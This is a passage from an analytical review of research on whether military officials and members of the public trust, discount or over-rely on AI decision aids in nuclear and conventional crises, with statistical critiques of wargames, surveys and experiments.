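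Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, examined the common assumption that junior personnel, including cadets, will readily trust AI. Lushenko discussed the research in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, and said that cadets can be trained to trust AI that directs humans in combat about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions, but that military culture has taught senior officers to support systems they distrust. If that is right, officials discount machine advice partly because of training and culture, which armed forces could change.

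### Whether distrust predicts behaviour

The surveys recorded what respondents said about AI, not how much weight they gave its advice. An official who rates their trust in AI at two out of five might still follow its advice with two minutes left to decide and no other information, while one who rates it at four might overrule it after a phone call from a trusted colleague.

There are signs that people can say they distrust AI and still follow its advice. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that Americans generally trust AI less than Chinese people do, but are often willing to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Low stated trust is therefore not much protection against over-reliance. The same could be true of officials, particularly if they fear blame for ignoring an alert that turns out to be correct.

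One military experiment fits the discounting view somewhat better. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI labels on video footage made no detectable difference to Australian officer cadets' decisions to shoot. The researchers had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. But the cadets could also see the scene for themselves. A president can't look at an incoming missile in the same way, and may have little besides a machine's warning to rely on.

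### Trust since 2023

Much of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. Kreps and colleagues surveyed the public the month before ChatGPT's release, and Lushenko surveyed the war college officers less than a year after it. Wehsener and colleagues suggested that officials might eventually overcome their distrust of AI, since automated systems already played a large part in intelligence and surveillance. They were unsure whether officials needed more knowledge of AI or better access to experts.

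Knowing more does not reliably make people trust AI more. In Lushenko's five-group experiment, officers with more education trusted military AI less, while Kreps and colleagues found the reverse among the public. Neither study assigned education at random, so other differences between people may explain both results. Lushenko also cites research showing that high initial trust in AI declines as users see it make errors. Daily use could therefore raise or lower officials' trust, depending on how well the tool works. Sparrow, a philosopher, warns in the podcast that people can be familiar with a technology without understanding it.

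More recent work has not settled how officials' trust has changed. At the Institute for Security and Technology's April 2025 workshop, more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and civil society participants discussed four imagined futures for AI in NC3. The discussion questions in the institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* covered over-reliance on AI-generated intelligence but not the possibility that officials might ignore correct warnings, and the document includes no new measure of trust. Defense One reported in May 2026 that training can make cadets at the US Military Academy more appropriately sceptical of AI. That is encouraging, but it concerns future officers after training and does not show how serving officials treat AI after years of ordinary use.

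No published study appears to have measured the same officials' trust in a nuclear AI aid before and after they began using AI regularly. Familiarity has probably made many officials more comfortable using AI for drafting and research, where they can see within minutes whether it has helped. It is much less clear that this comfort would extend to a launch warning, because nobody has practice judging whether an AI system is right about a real nuclear attack.

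## The view that AI changes little in how people manage a crisis

Some researchers expect AI advice to change little in how leaders manage a crisis, which would make it less important whether officials trust it. They expect leaders to look for more information, talk to the other side, and combine diplomacy with military moves that show resolve, as leaders did in the Cold War. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for example, John F. Kennedy ordered a naval quarantine while exchanging letters with Nikita Khrushchev. On this view, an AI aid would have been one more source of advice for Kennedy and would hardly have changed what he did.

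*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) reports a result close to this view. In a workshop, technology and regional experts considered a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan with an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts wanted to know how the assistant worked before giving it any credence, and to weigh its recommendations against those of the humans at the table. It became "just another voice in the process". However, one expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, which suggests that it could be rather influential. The workshop also had no comparison group, and the scenario was not specifically nuclear.

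An AI Frontiers article gives a military reason to expect little change. Armed forces want AI mainly to find and hit moving targets quickly, but they plan to use nuclear weapons against large targets, most of them chosen in advance. However, the same article argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, misperception and shorter decision times. A crisis could therefore become more dangerous even if leaders kept the decision to themselves.

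### Better information as a calming influence

Some researchers think AI could even make crises safer. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that deterrence is more likely to fail when states misread each other's capabilities and intentions. Software that helps states judge these more accurately should therefore strengthen deterrence, if the algorithms are reliable and the data not too biased. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that recognizing a launch faster could give a leader more time to think, and so reduce the pressure to strike first on a false warning. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also sees a role for AI in early warning, provided people understand the risks better. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes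 reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use LLMs to understand how a crisis might escalate.

Suppose a rival disperses its bombers, and a leader puts the chance that it is preparing an attack at 30 percent. An AI aid that tells attacks from exercises correctly 90 percent of the time reports an exercise. The leader's estimate should fall to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 4.5 percent

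If the aid reports an attack instead, the estimate should rise to about 79 percent. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each report is, stays at 30 percent. So good information calms leaders only when they fear an attack that isn't coming, and the argument depends on most crises being of that kind. Even in those crises, this aid would mistake one exercise in ten for an attack.

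The calculation also assumes that the aid's report adds to what the leader already knows. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) gives an example in which it would not have. In November 1979, a training tape loaded by mistake into an operational US warning computer caused a false alarm. A realistic tape contains the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI system combining all those data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Only someone able to look beyond the sensors could have found the error. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* similarly warns that AI tools may distort the information leaders use and the choices they consider.

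*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* finds logical arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence to decide between them. A set of games from 2023 comes closest to testing the view that AI changes little.

### The CSIS Futures Lab games

*Algorithmic Stability* reports two tabletop exercises that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran as a randomised experiment. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security, and none received an AI aid. The crisis was between two nuclear-armed states, each able to retaliate after a first strike.

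Players played Green State. Its treaty ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, Green's nuclear rival. CSIS used fictional countries to limit the influence of players' existing beliefs about real ones, such as China. It also secretly scripted Purple's moves, so that Purple escalated in each of three rounds whatever Green did.

CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and put them in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives, differing only in the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. The informed group learned how extensive Purple's AI capabilities were compared with Green's. The uninformed group knew that Purple had such systems but not how it had built them into its decision-making.

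The script gave both groups identical events, which made the comparison cleaner. But it also had Purple attack no matter what players did, so the games could show what players preferred but not whether their choices would have prevented a war.

### What the players chose

In the first round, each player responded to the dispute by picking three options from a menu of 24. The menu had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options, ranked from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of option they chose or in the average level of escalation. No player relied on a single kind, which CSIS takes as a sign that some features of strategy will stay constant despite new technology.

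That is less impressive given the menu. Of the 2,024 ways to pick three options from 24, only 80 use a single kind, so someone choosing at random would combine different kinds 96 percent of the time.

The two groups' averages were similar, but their choices were distributed differently. The informed group chose the mildest options ten times and the uninformed group four times, while level-three options made up 36 percent of the informed group's choices and 60 percent of the uninformed group's. CSIS attributes this to informed players expecting Purple's AI to notice weak signals, and uninformed players probing to see how Purple would react. If every choice were independent, the 95 percent interval for the 24-point gap would run from about 2 to 46 points. But each player made three choices, so they may not be independent, and looking for the largest gap across six levels will probably turn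 up a sizable one even by chance.

The discussions were alike in most respects. Both groups wanted diplomacy and more surveillance of the region, and worried that Purple's AI might misread the extra surveillance. The uninformed players put more effort into diplomatic contact to reduce their uncertainty. CSIS argues that an AI system trained on past events would probably treat extra surveillance as routine, since wars are rare. That is plausible, but the same tendency could make the system slow to recognise preparations for a real attack.

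In the second round, Purple's cruise missiles hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's military network it should affect: sensors, data processing, communications, decision-making or weapons. Informed players favoured decision-making, hoping to slow the crisis and make it harder for Purple to retaliate at machine speed. CSIS says both that they preferred to target data processing and that they wanted to spare it, because data centres often share sites with energy and telecommunications infrastructure. Uninformed players preferred to hit weapons, which would reduce Purple's ability to retaliate whatever software it used. Some players feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on old data. The difference in targets between informed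 and uninformed players was not statistically significant.

Players also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation, from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large-scale nuclear attack on civilian targets). Both groups expected limited conventional retaliation.

In the third round, Purple attacked both countries. It struck Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. Both groups now saw a higher risk of conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces, and the difference between them was again not significant. But informed players chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out, while uninformed players chose a stronger conventional attack and argued for "escalating to de-escalate".

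| Round | What CSIS compared between the groups | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kinds of option chosen | No |
| 1 | Average level of escalation | No |
| 2 and 3 | Part of Purple's network to target | No |
| 2 | Estimated risk of nuclear escalation | No |
| 3 | Estimated risk of nuclear escalation | No |
| 3 | Strength of the conventional response | Yes |

The result in the last row fits poorly with CSIS's main finding that AI had no observable effect on strategy. CSIS acknowledges the result and concludes that ignorance about a rival's AI makes escalation more likely once fighting has begun. The result could also be due to chance. Even if AI made no difference, six independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one significant result about 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶).

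### Purple's AI was not Green's adviser

The games tested how people react to information about an enemy's AI, not to advice from their own. A player on Green's side could be unmoved by what Purple's software can do and still follow a 67 percent estimate of attack from Green's own software, as some of Burga's participants did. CSIS thinks the greater risk probably lies in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis, which its games did not examine. It has since tested the foreign-policy advice that language models give, but those tests don't show what people would do with the advice.

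Both groups also faced a rival with AI. The test compared players who knew about Purple's systems with players who did not, so if the presence of AI alone made everyone more cautious or more aggressive, both groups would have shifted together and the test would have missed the effect. CSIS suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, calls for repeated experimental wargames that vary factors such as whether players have AI decision support, which would address the question about advice more directly.

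The scenario may also have favored the view that AI changes little. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident that they can retaliate have less reason to take risks with AI, and CSIS gave both rivals the ability to retaliate. A state that feared losing its arsenal in a first strike, as North Korea might, could react very differently to news about an enemy's AI.

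### What 29 players can detect

A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent level, two groups of *n* people each need a true difference of about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*) standard deviations

With 15 people in each group, the smallest difference the games could reliably detect was 1.02 standard deviations. If the risk ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the groups' averages would have had to differ by about a full point, the gap between expecting a limited conventional clash and expecting conventional strikes on nuclear forces. For a yes-or-no choice on which people split about evenly, the smallest detectable difference was 2.8 × √(0.5/15), or about 51 percentage points. The games could reliably detect a change from roughly 25 to 75 percent of players choosing to strike,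 but not a much smaller change.

Burga found a difference of 23 percentage points. A test with 15 people per group would miss a true difference of that size about three times in four if the choice was evenly split. The groups may have been even smaller, since the first-round figures imply about 39 choices per group, or 13 players making three choices each. A difference of half a standard deviation could matter a great deal in a nuclear crisis, but detecting it would take about 63 people per group.

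These calculations treat the players as independent, but the players talked in a room together. If the answers of *m* people in a room have a correlation of *r*, the room provides about as much evidence as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a modest correlation of 0.1, a room of 15 provides about as much evidence as six independent people, and two rooms half that size provide about as much as nine. The uninformed players' shared enthusiasm for "escalating to de-escalate" may have come from the information they lacked, or from one persuasive player.

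CSIS says that it needs more observations, and that differences in age, gender and type of experience could have affected the results. Other researchers have run much larger games, such as the 580-player cyber-nuclear wargame that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer report in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reasonably argues that the value of a game played only once or twice lies partly in how players reach their decisions. The CSIS games are informative in this respect. They show, for example, that players worried that extra surveillance could alarm Purple's software, although nobody can say how common that worry would be among real officials.

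### Whether anyone had tested the opposite claim

CSIS reasonably replies to sceptics that the people predicting escalation had not tested their claims. It says they relied on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames meant to illustrate a problem. DefenceTalk's *Future of war deterrence in the age of thinking machines* summarises one such wargame, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A single game shows how escalation could happen, but not how much AI adds to the risk. A small randomised experiment is better evidence, even if its null results are weak.

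There was slightly more earlier research than CSIS suggests. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022), published months before the games, reports two survey experiments with US national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI rather than humans had analysed the intelligence. They were also more inclined to retaliate for an accident that killed American troops if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators.

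These experiments concerned crises between states in general, not specifically nuclear ones, but they are evidence that AI can change what experienced people choose. The result about accidents is harder to reconcile with the view that a rival's AI matters little, although an accident that kills troops is far more provocative than a line in an intelligence estimate. The result about intelligence analysis doesn't contradict the CSIS games, because CSIS never varied whether a person or AI analysed Green's intelligence. The same official could be unconcerned that Purple uses AI and still hold back from a strike because AI produced Green's own analysis.

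## Whether people respond to the machine or to the advice

Someone who strikes after an AI system estimates a 67 percent chance of attack may trust machines too much, or may simply believe any adviser who seems well informed. If the problem is trust in machines, governments could reduce the danger by having human analysts make the estimates. That would not help if people were just as likely to act on the same mistakes when they came from an analyst.

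### One warning under two labels

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need three groups. One receives no advice, another receives advice labelled as coming from AI, and a third receives the same advice, in the same words, labelled as coming from a human analyst. The total effect of the AI advice then splits into two parts:

(AI group − no-advice group) = (human group − no-advice group) + (AI group − human group)

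Suppose 10 percent of people strike without advice and 30 percent strike after the AI's warning. If 30 percent also strike after the analyst's warning, the whole increase is ordinary deference to an adviser. If 15 percent strike after the analyst's warning, the AI label accounts for 15 of the 20 points. If 40 percent do, people trust the AI less than the analyst, even though its advice tripled the share who strike. Burga's experiment had no human-advice group, so its results are compatible with all three possibilities.

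Comparing labels shows only which adviser people trust more. People who follow an AI system and an analyst equally often may still be following both too often.

### Weight on advice

Earlier examples in which someone gave an aid's estimate a certain weight used a standard measure, weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first puts the chance of attack at 20 percent, then hears an estimate of 67 percent and moves to 45 percent, they have given the advice a weight of (45 − 20) / (67 − 20) = 25/47, or about 0.53. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

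Whether 0.53 is too much depends on the adviser. If the person's errors and the adviser's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

*p* / (*p* + *a*)

where *p* is the person's average squared error and *a* is the adviser's. For two equally accurate judges this is 0.5, so 0.53 would be about right. If the adviser's average squared error is four times the person's, the best weight is 0.2, and 0.53 would be serious over-reliance.

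The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the person's first estimate. Someone who moves from 65 to 70 percent after advice of 67 percent gets a weight of 2.5, which is a poor indicator of trust. Researchers also have to ask for an estimate before giving the advice, and people who have just committed to a number may be reluctant to change it. A real leader might see the machine's estimate before forming any view.

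When people choose between two answers instead of giving a number, researchers usually measure how often they switch answers. This measure is cruder because it misses anyone who becomes less sure but keeps the same answer.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment to compare the two labels in a military setting, though not a nuclear one. Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They ran the survey in 2022 and published the final version in 2024. About 1,000 respondents came from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

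Respondents learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five images with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more images, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Part of the aircraft was hidden, and in the harder images one of the three features was completely hidden.

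After each answer, respondents usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things about this advice:

- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing"
- whether the advice was right or wrong

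This gave eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, respondents received no advice and had to keep their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn call the two descriptions of testing "high confidence" and "low confidence", but these labels refer to the adviser's preparation, not its confidence about a particular aircraft.

Respondents changed 23 percent of their answers after receiving advice. That understates the influence of the advice, since respondents had little reason to switch when it agreed with their first answer. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds, however skilled the respondent was. If respondents switched only when contradicted, they followed contrary advice about 46 percent of the time. Some switches may have had nothing to do with the advice, and the no-advice rounds can't show how many because respondents could not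 change their answers in them.

Following the advice this often was not obviously unreasonable. The average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice images right, barely better than guessing, and people who do that poorly on their own have good reason to take advice from almost any source.

### A small difference between AI and human advice

Respondents switched most often for the extensively tested human analyst, followed by the extensively tested AI. When the adviser was still being tested, respondents switched more often for the AI than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who seems prone to human error.

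Any such reversal must be small. The human could lead among tested advisers and the AI among untested ones only if testing mattered more for the human. But Horowitz and Kahn ran separate regressions for the two kinds of adviser and found that testing had almost the same effect on both. Other features of the task also had similar effects for both.

| Feature | Change in switching after AI advice | Change in switching after human advice |
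|---|---|---|
| Harder instead of easier round | +3.5 points | +4.1 points |
| Adviser extensively tested | +1.7 points | +1.6 points |
| Each additional practice image identified correctly | −1.1 points | −0.8 points |

Given the standard errors, the effect of testing could be up to about one point larger for the human than for the AI. The human's lead among tested advisers and the AI's lead among untested ones could therefore total at most about one point.

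One of the study's regressions puts switching 4.5 points higher in rounds with AI advice, but that is about the gap one would expect if the label made no difference. The comparison group appears to include the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch. If AI and human advice each had a switching rate of 23 percent, four-fifths of the comparison rounds would be at 23 percent and one-fifth at zero, for an average of 18.4 percent, or 4.6 points below the AI rounds. This is only a rough check, because the regression also adjusts for other features.

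Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later found a similar pattern in *What is Human in Judgment?*, which looked at 702 of the original respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their switching rate was 12.1 percent after AI advice and 11.1 percent after human advice, and the difference was not statistically significant. Elsewhere, Kahn and colleagues give this group's overall rate as 23 percent, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than their levels. Military cadets who did the same task in 2025 also treated the two sources almost alike. Kahn and colleagues describe the differences between conditions in the full public sample as significant, but with about 40,000 rounds per label, even a gap of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant.

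The clearest sign that the label mattered comes from respondents who got all five practice images right. They switched their answers about 24 percent of the time when the advice came from the tested human analyst and about 20 percent when it came from the tested AI. Skilled people may be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. But this is one subgroup among many, and the difference could be due to chance.

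In other settings, task difficulty may matter more. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three online experiments in which people's reliance on algorithms grew relative to their reliance on other people as tasks became harder. In harder rounds, Horowitz and Kahn's respondents increased their reliance on both advisers by similar amounts. The results may differ because a military analyst is a stronger alternative to an algorithm than the opinions of people in general.

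### The curve linking AI knowledge to reliance

Horowitz and Kahn mainly argue that reliance on AI first rises and then falls as people learn more about it. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot have learned its limits.

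They measured background in AI on an index from 0 to 1 that combined familiarity with AI, experience of using it or programming, and two quiz questions. They then estimated the probability of switching after AI advice:

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

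The evidence for the rise is fairly good, but the evidence for the fall is much weaker. For someone with a score of *b* on the combined index, the fitted curve changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

The fitted curve peaks at *b* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so the falling part of the curve depends on a small minority. The raw switching rates peak at a much lower score, near the average of about 0.22.

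The 16 percent at the end of the combined curve corresponds to a score of 1, which nobody achieved. At the highest actual score, 0.86, the formula gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. The end of the knowledge curve is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly. A relationship that rises and then levels off can also produce a statistically significant squared term like the one in the formula.

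A more basic problem is that the curve covers only rounds with AI advice, so it can't show whether people with a middling background in AI are especially deferential to machines or just more willing to change their minds. Horowitz and Kahn have the data to plot the same curve for human advice, which would help to answer this. They also could not assign people's background in AI at random, so it may be correlated with age, education or profession. The statistical model adjusts for some of these but can't adjust for everything.

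Switching also doesn't by itself show automation bias, because half of the advice may have been right. A better test of the theory is whether people who know more about AI switch at the right times. Horowitz and Kahn looked at respondents who did poorly during practice and then changed their answers after AI advice. About half of the changes corrected a mistake among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people judge when to follow it, though here too this knowledge was not randomly assigned.

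### Intelligence that could justify a strike

The label seems to matter more when the advice could lead someone to use force. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of an AI decision-support system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

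In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

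The sample is large for a study of military personnel. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants and split them evenly between the two sources, the margin of error on the difference in approval would be about 6 percentage points. The experiments could therefore detect a moderate labeling effect, which the CSIS games, with 29 players, would almost certainly have missed.

The result shows that participants trusted the human officers more, but not that they were algorithm-averse in the strict sense, because there is often no agreed right answer about whether to accept civilian deaths for a military gain. Participants may have been too sceptical of the AI or too trusting of the officers. For the same reason, they may have relied too much on AI even if they approved fewer AI-sourced strikes. If the intelligence justified approving 40 percent of strikes, and participants approved 60 percent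 from the AI and 70 percent from the officers, they would have relied too much on both.

The effect of extra detail suggests that much of the discount came from missing information. Participants may have assumed that a human officer had good reasons even when the officer didn't give them, but wanted to see the machine's reasons. That would fit the officials in the 2023 nuclear tabletop exercise who distrusted AI partly because it was hard to understand. If so, more convincing explanations could make officials more willing to act on AI warnings, including wrong ones.

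Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found a similar reluctance to act on AI-analysed intelligence among US national security experts. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies involved different countries and kinds of decision. Lower stakes may explain why the aircraft study found so little difference between the sources, since misidentifying an aircraft on a screen feels less serious than approving a strike. But the participants, tasks and dates also differed, so nobody can yet attribute the contrast to stakes alone.

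Both results on the use of force also have two possible explanations, with opposite implications for a nuclear false alarm. People may give less weight to anything AI reports, or they may only be reluctant to use force based on an AI report. A leader who discounts AI in general might dismiss a correct AI report that an alarm is false, and launch, while one who is only reluctant to use force based on AI could accept the report and wait. An experiment could separate the explanations by having the AI and the analyst each report an attack to some participants and a false alarm to others.

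### Experiments without a human adviser

Several other experiments compare people who have AI with people who do not. They can show whether a tool is useful or changes behaviour, but not whether people are responding to the machine or to the advice.

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave German soldiers 30 minutes to analyse 50 news articles about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. Fourteen soldiers had an AI tool that answered questions in plain language, summarised articles and highlighted names and places. Another 15 used the same interface with ordinary keyword search and no AI. The AI group's answers were better, and its probability estimates were closer to those of experienced analysts who had worked without a time limit.

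The tool helped soldiers find information but did not recommend a decision. A fair human comparison would be an assistant who searched and summarised the same articles, but the study did not include one. The AI search gave wrong answers to two trick questions, yet the AI group did worse than the control group on only one of the 21 items. The soldiers with AI therefore did better than those without it on at least one trick question, which is a small piece of evidence against blind deference. The AI group had 14 people, so the result may not mean much.

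Christopher Whyte's "Bolts from the blue" tested AI in simulated crises with military and policy professionals. The VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, says the two simulations compared having no AI, using AI as a decision aid and giving AI authority to decide. With AI as an aid, participants behaved much as they did in a traditional crisis. When AI had authority, they hesitated and asked for more intelligence. This suggests that the machine's role matters more than its presence. But adding an AI aid changes both the information people have and its source. If one change made people bolder and the other made them more cautious, the effects could cancel out.

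No published experiment appears to have given people the same advice in a nuclear crisis, labelled as coming from an AI in some cases and a human in others. Pogrebna describes a workshop that simulated a nuclear crisis but did not make this comparison. Strategic analysts, former military advisers and others worked through the crisis three times. They first used conventional intelligence and diplomacy, then faced AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and finally also received AI warnings about possible bias in their own thinking. The warnings did not recommend any action.

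Every group played the rounds in the same order, so any change between rounds could have come from practice with the scenario rather than from the technology. Participants accepted the AI's output when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it did not. This pattern may not be specific to AI, since people often treat human advisers the same way and the workshop did not test the same output labelled as human advice.

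## Whether officers and officials respond as the public does

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, whom researchers can recruit by the thousand. In a real crisis, an AI aid's warning would go to officers, advisers and perhaps a head of state. No published study appears to have given an AI aid to both the public and such officials in the same nuclear scenario. The nearest evidence comes from cadets who used an AI aid to identify aircraft, and from legislators and officials who answered questions about nuclear crises without AI help.

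### Starting points and reactions

Officials could differ from the public in how readily they would use nuclear weapons without any advice, or in how far advice moves them. Suppose 30 percent of the public would strike without a warning from an AI aid and 50 percent would strike with one. Officials are more cautious, and only 5 percent of them would strike without the warning. That leaves open how many would strike with it:

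| Group | Strike without the warning | Strike with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Officials, if the warning adds as many points | 5% | 25% | +20 points |
| Officials, if the warning multiplies the odds equally | 5% | 11% | +6 points |
| Officials, if they ignore the warning | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

Odds are the chance of striking divided by the chance of not striking. The warning raises the public's odds from 30/70 to 50/50, a factor of 2.33. Multiplying the officials' odds of 5/95 by the same factor raises their chance of striking from 5 percent to about 11 percent. The officials' response is therefore the same as the public's when measured in odds, but less than a third as large in percentage points.

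An aid can also change officials' beliefs without changing their choices. Burga's mostly lay participants were equally likely to launch or not when they put the chance of an attack at 61 percent. If officials need to be 90 percent sure before launching, they could fully accept an aid's estimate of 67 percent and still almost never launch. Researchers who recorded only launches would wrongly conclude that the officials had ignored the aid.

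### How reluctant officials are to begin with

There is good evidence that elites and the public start from different views on nuclear weapons. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel survey experiments on US military officers and strategists and on the US public, surveying the public both before and after the war in Ukraine began. The public was willing to support nuclear use, while the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant. Smetana and Onderco (2022), in *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, found that German citizens and parliamentarians differed in important ways on NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found substantial differences between British citizens and parliamentarians.

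The share of Burga's participants who launched with a trusted aid, 31.4 percent, is therefore a poor forecast of the share of officials who would. Burga's results could still be a fair guide to whether a trusted aid makes officials more likely to launch, because that depends on how they react to the aid rather than how willing they are to launch without it.

Researchers disagree about why the starting points differ. Logan found that members of the public who knew a lot about nuclear weapons or cared a lot about the issue were less likely to support nuclear use, which made them more like the elite sample. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist who compared elites and the public across many subjects in 2022, put more weight on who the elites are. His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many gaps in political attitudes to "basic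 compositional differences" and not to expertise.

Kertzer's evidence comes from surveys in which American leaders and the American public answered the same foreign-policy questions between 1975 and 2018. The raw correlation between the two groups' attitudes ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. But a high correlation doesn't mean the two groups agree. If officials were exactly 20 points less willing than the public to support force on every question, the correlation would still be 1.

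If demographics explain the gap, researchers can give more weight to members of the public who resemble officials in age, sex and education. If knowledge explains it, they should analyze respondents who know about nuclear weapons separately. Burga had only about eight participants with expertise in nuclear security, so a useful test would need a much larger sample. Logan did not assign knowledge at random either, so a link between knowledge and caution may arise because cautious people are more inclined to read about nuclear war.

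### Whether the same treatment moves both groups

Kertzer also collected 162 treatment effects from experiments that researchers had run on both elites and the public. The effects differed significantly between the two groups in 39 cases (24 percent), or in 19 (12 percent) after a correction for the number of tests. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop* that more than 98 percent of the effects did not differ in sign. These figures seem to justify applying results from the public to officials.

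Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result held up in many checks but is less reassuring than it looks. When they removed 23 treatments that were placebos, had no political content or only checked respondents' understanding, and pooled treatments that were nearly the same, the share of effects that differed between elites and the public rose from 12 to 23 percent.

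They also noticed that only 28 of the treatments had a statistically significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. A treatment that has almost no effect on either group will show little difference between them. Of the 28 that did affect the public, 43 percent had a significantly different effect on elites.

That 43 percent may be too high, because a treatment is more likely to reach significance in the public sample if chance has exaggerated its effect there, which also exaggerates the gap between the public and elites. The 12 percent is probably too low for a treatment with a real effect, such as an AI recommendation that raises the launch rate by 23 points, as in Burga's experiment. The direction of that effect seems fairly likely to carry over to officials, but nobody should count on its size being the same.

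Small elite samples make it easy to miss a difference. With 117 officials split into two groups of about 58, and a public sample so large that its error hardly matters, the smallest difference in treatment effects that researchers could reliably detect on an evenly split choice is

2.8 × √(0.5/58) ≈ 0.26

or 26 percentage points. If a warning raised the share of the public who would strike by 15 points and had no effect at all on officials, a study of this size would miss the difference about two times in three. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take nearly 800 officials.

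### Cadets and young civilians

Kahn and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how soldiers and civilians treat AI advice, although not in a nuclear scenario. In May 2025, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had given to the public in nine countries. The director of a required international relations course emailed 529 cadets and offered a little extra credit, and 236 completed the survey. The study compared these cadets with the 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey.

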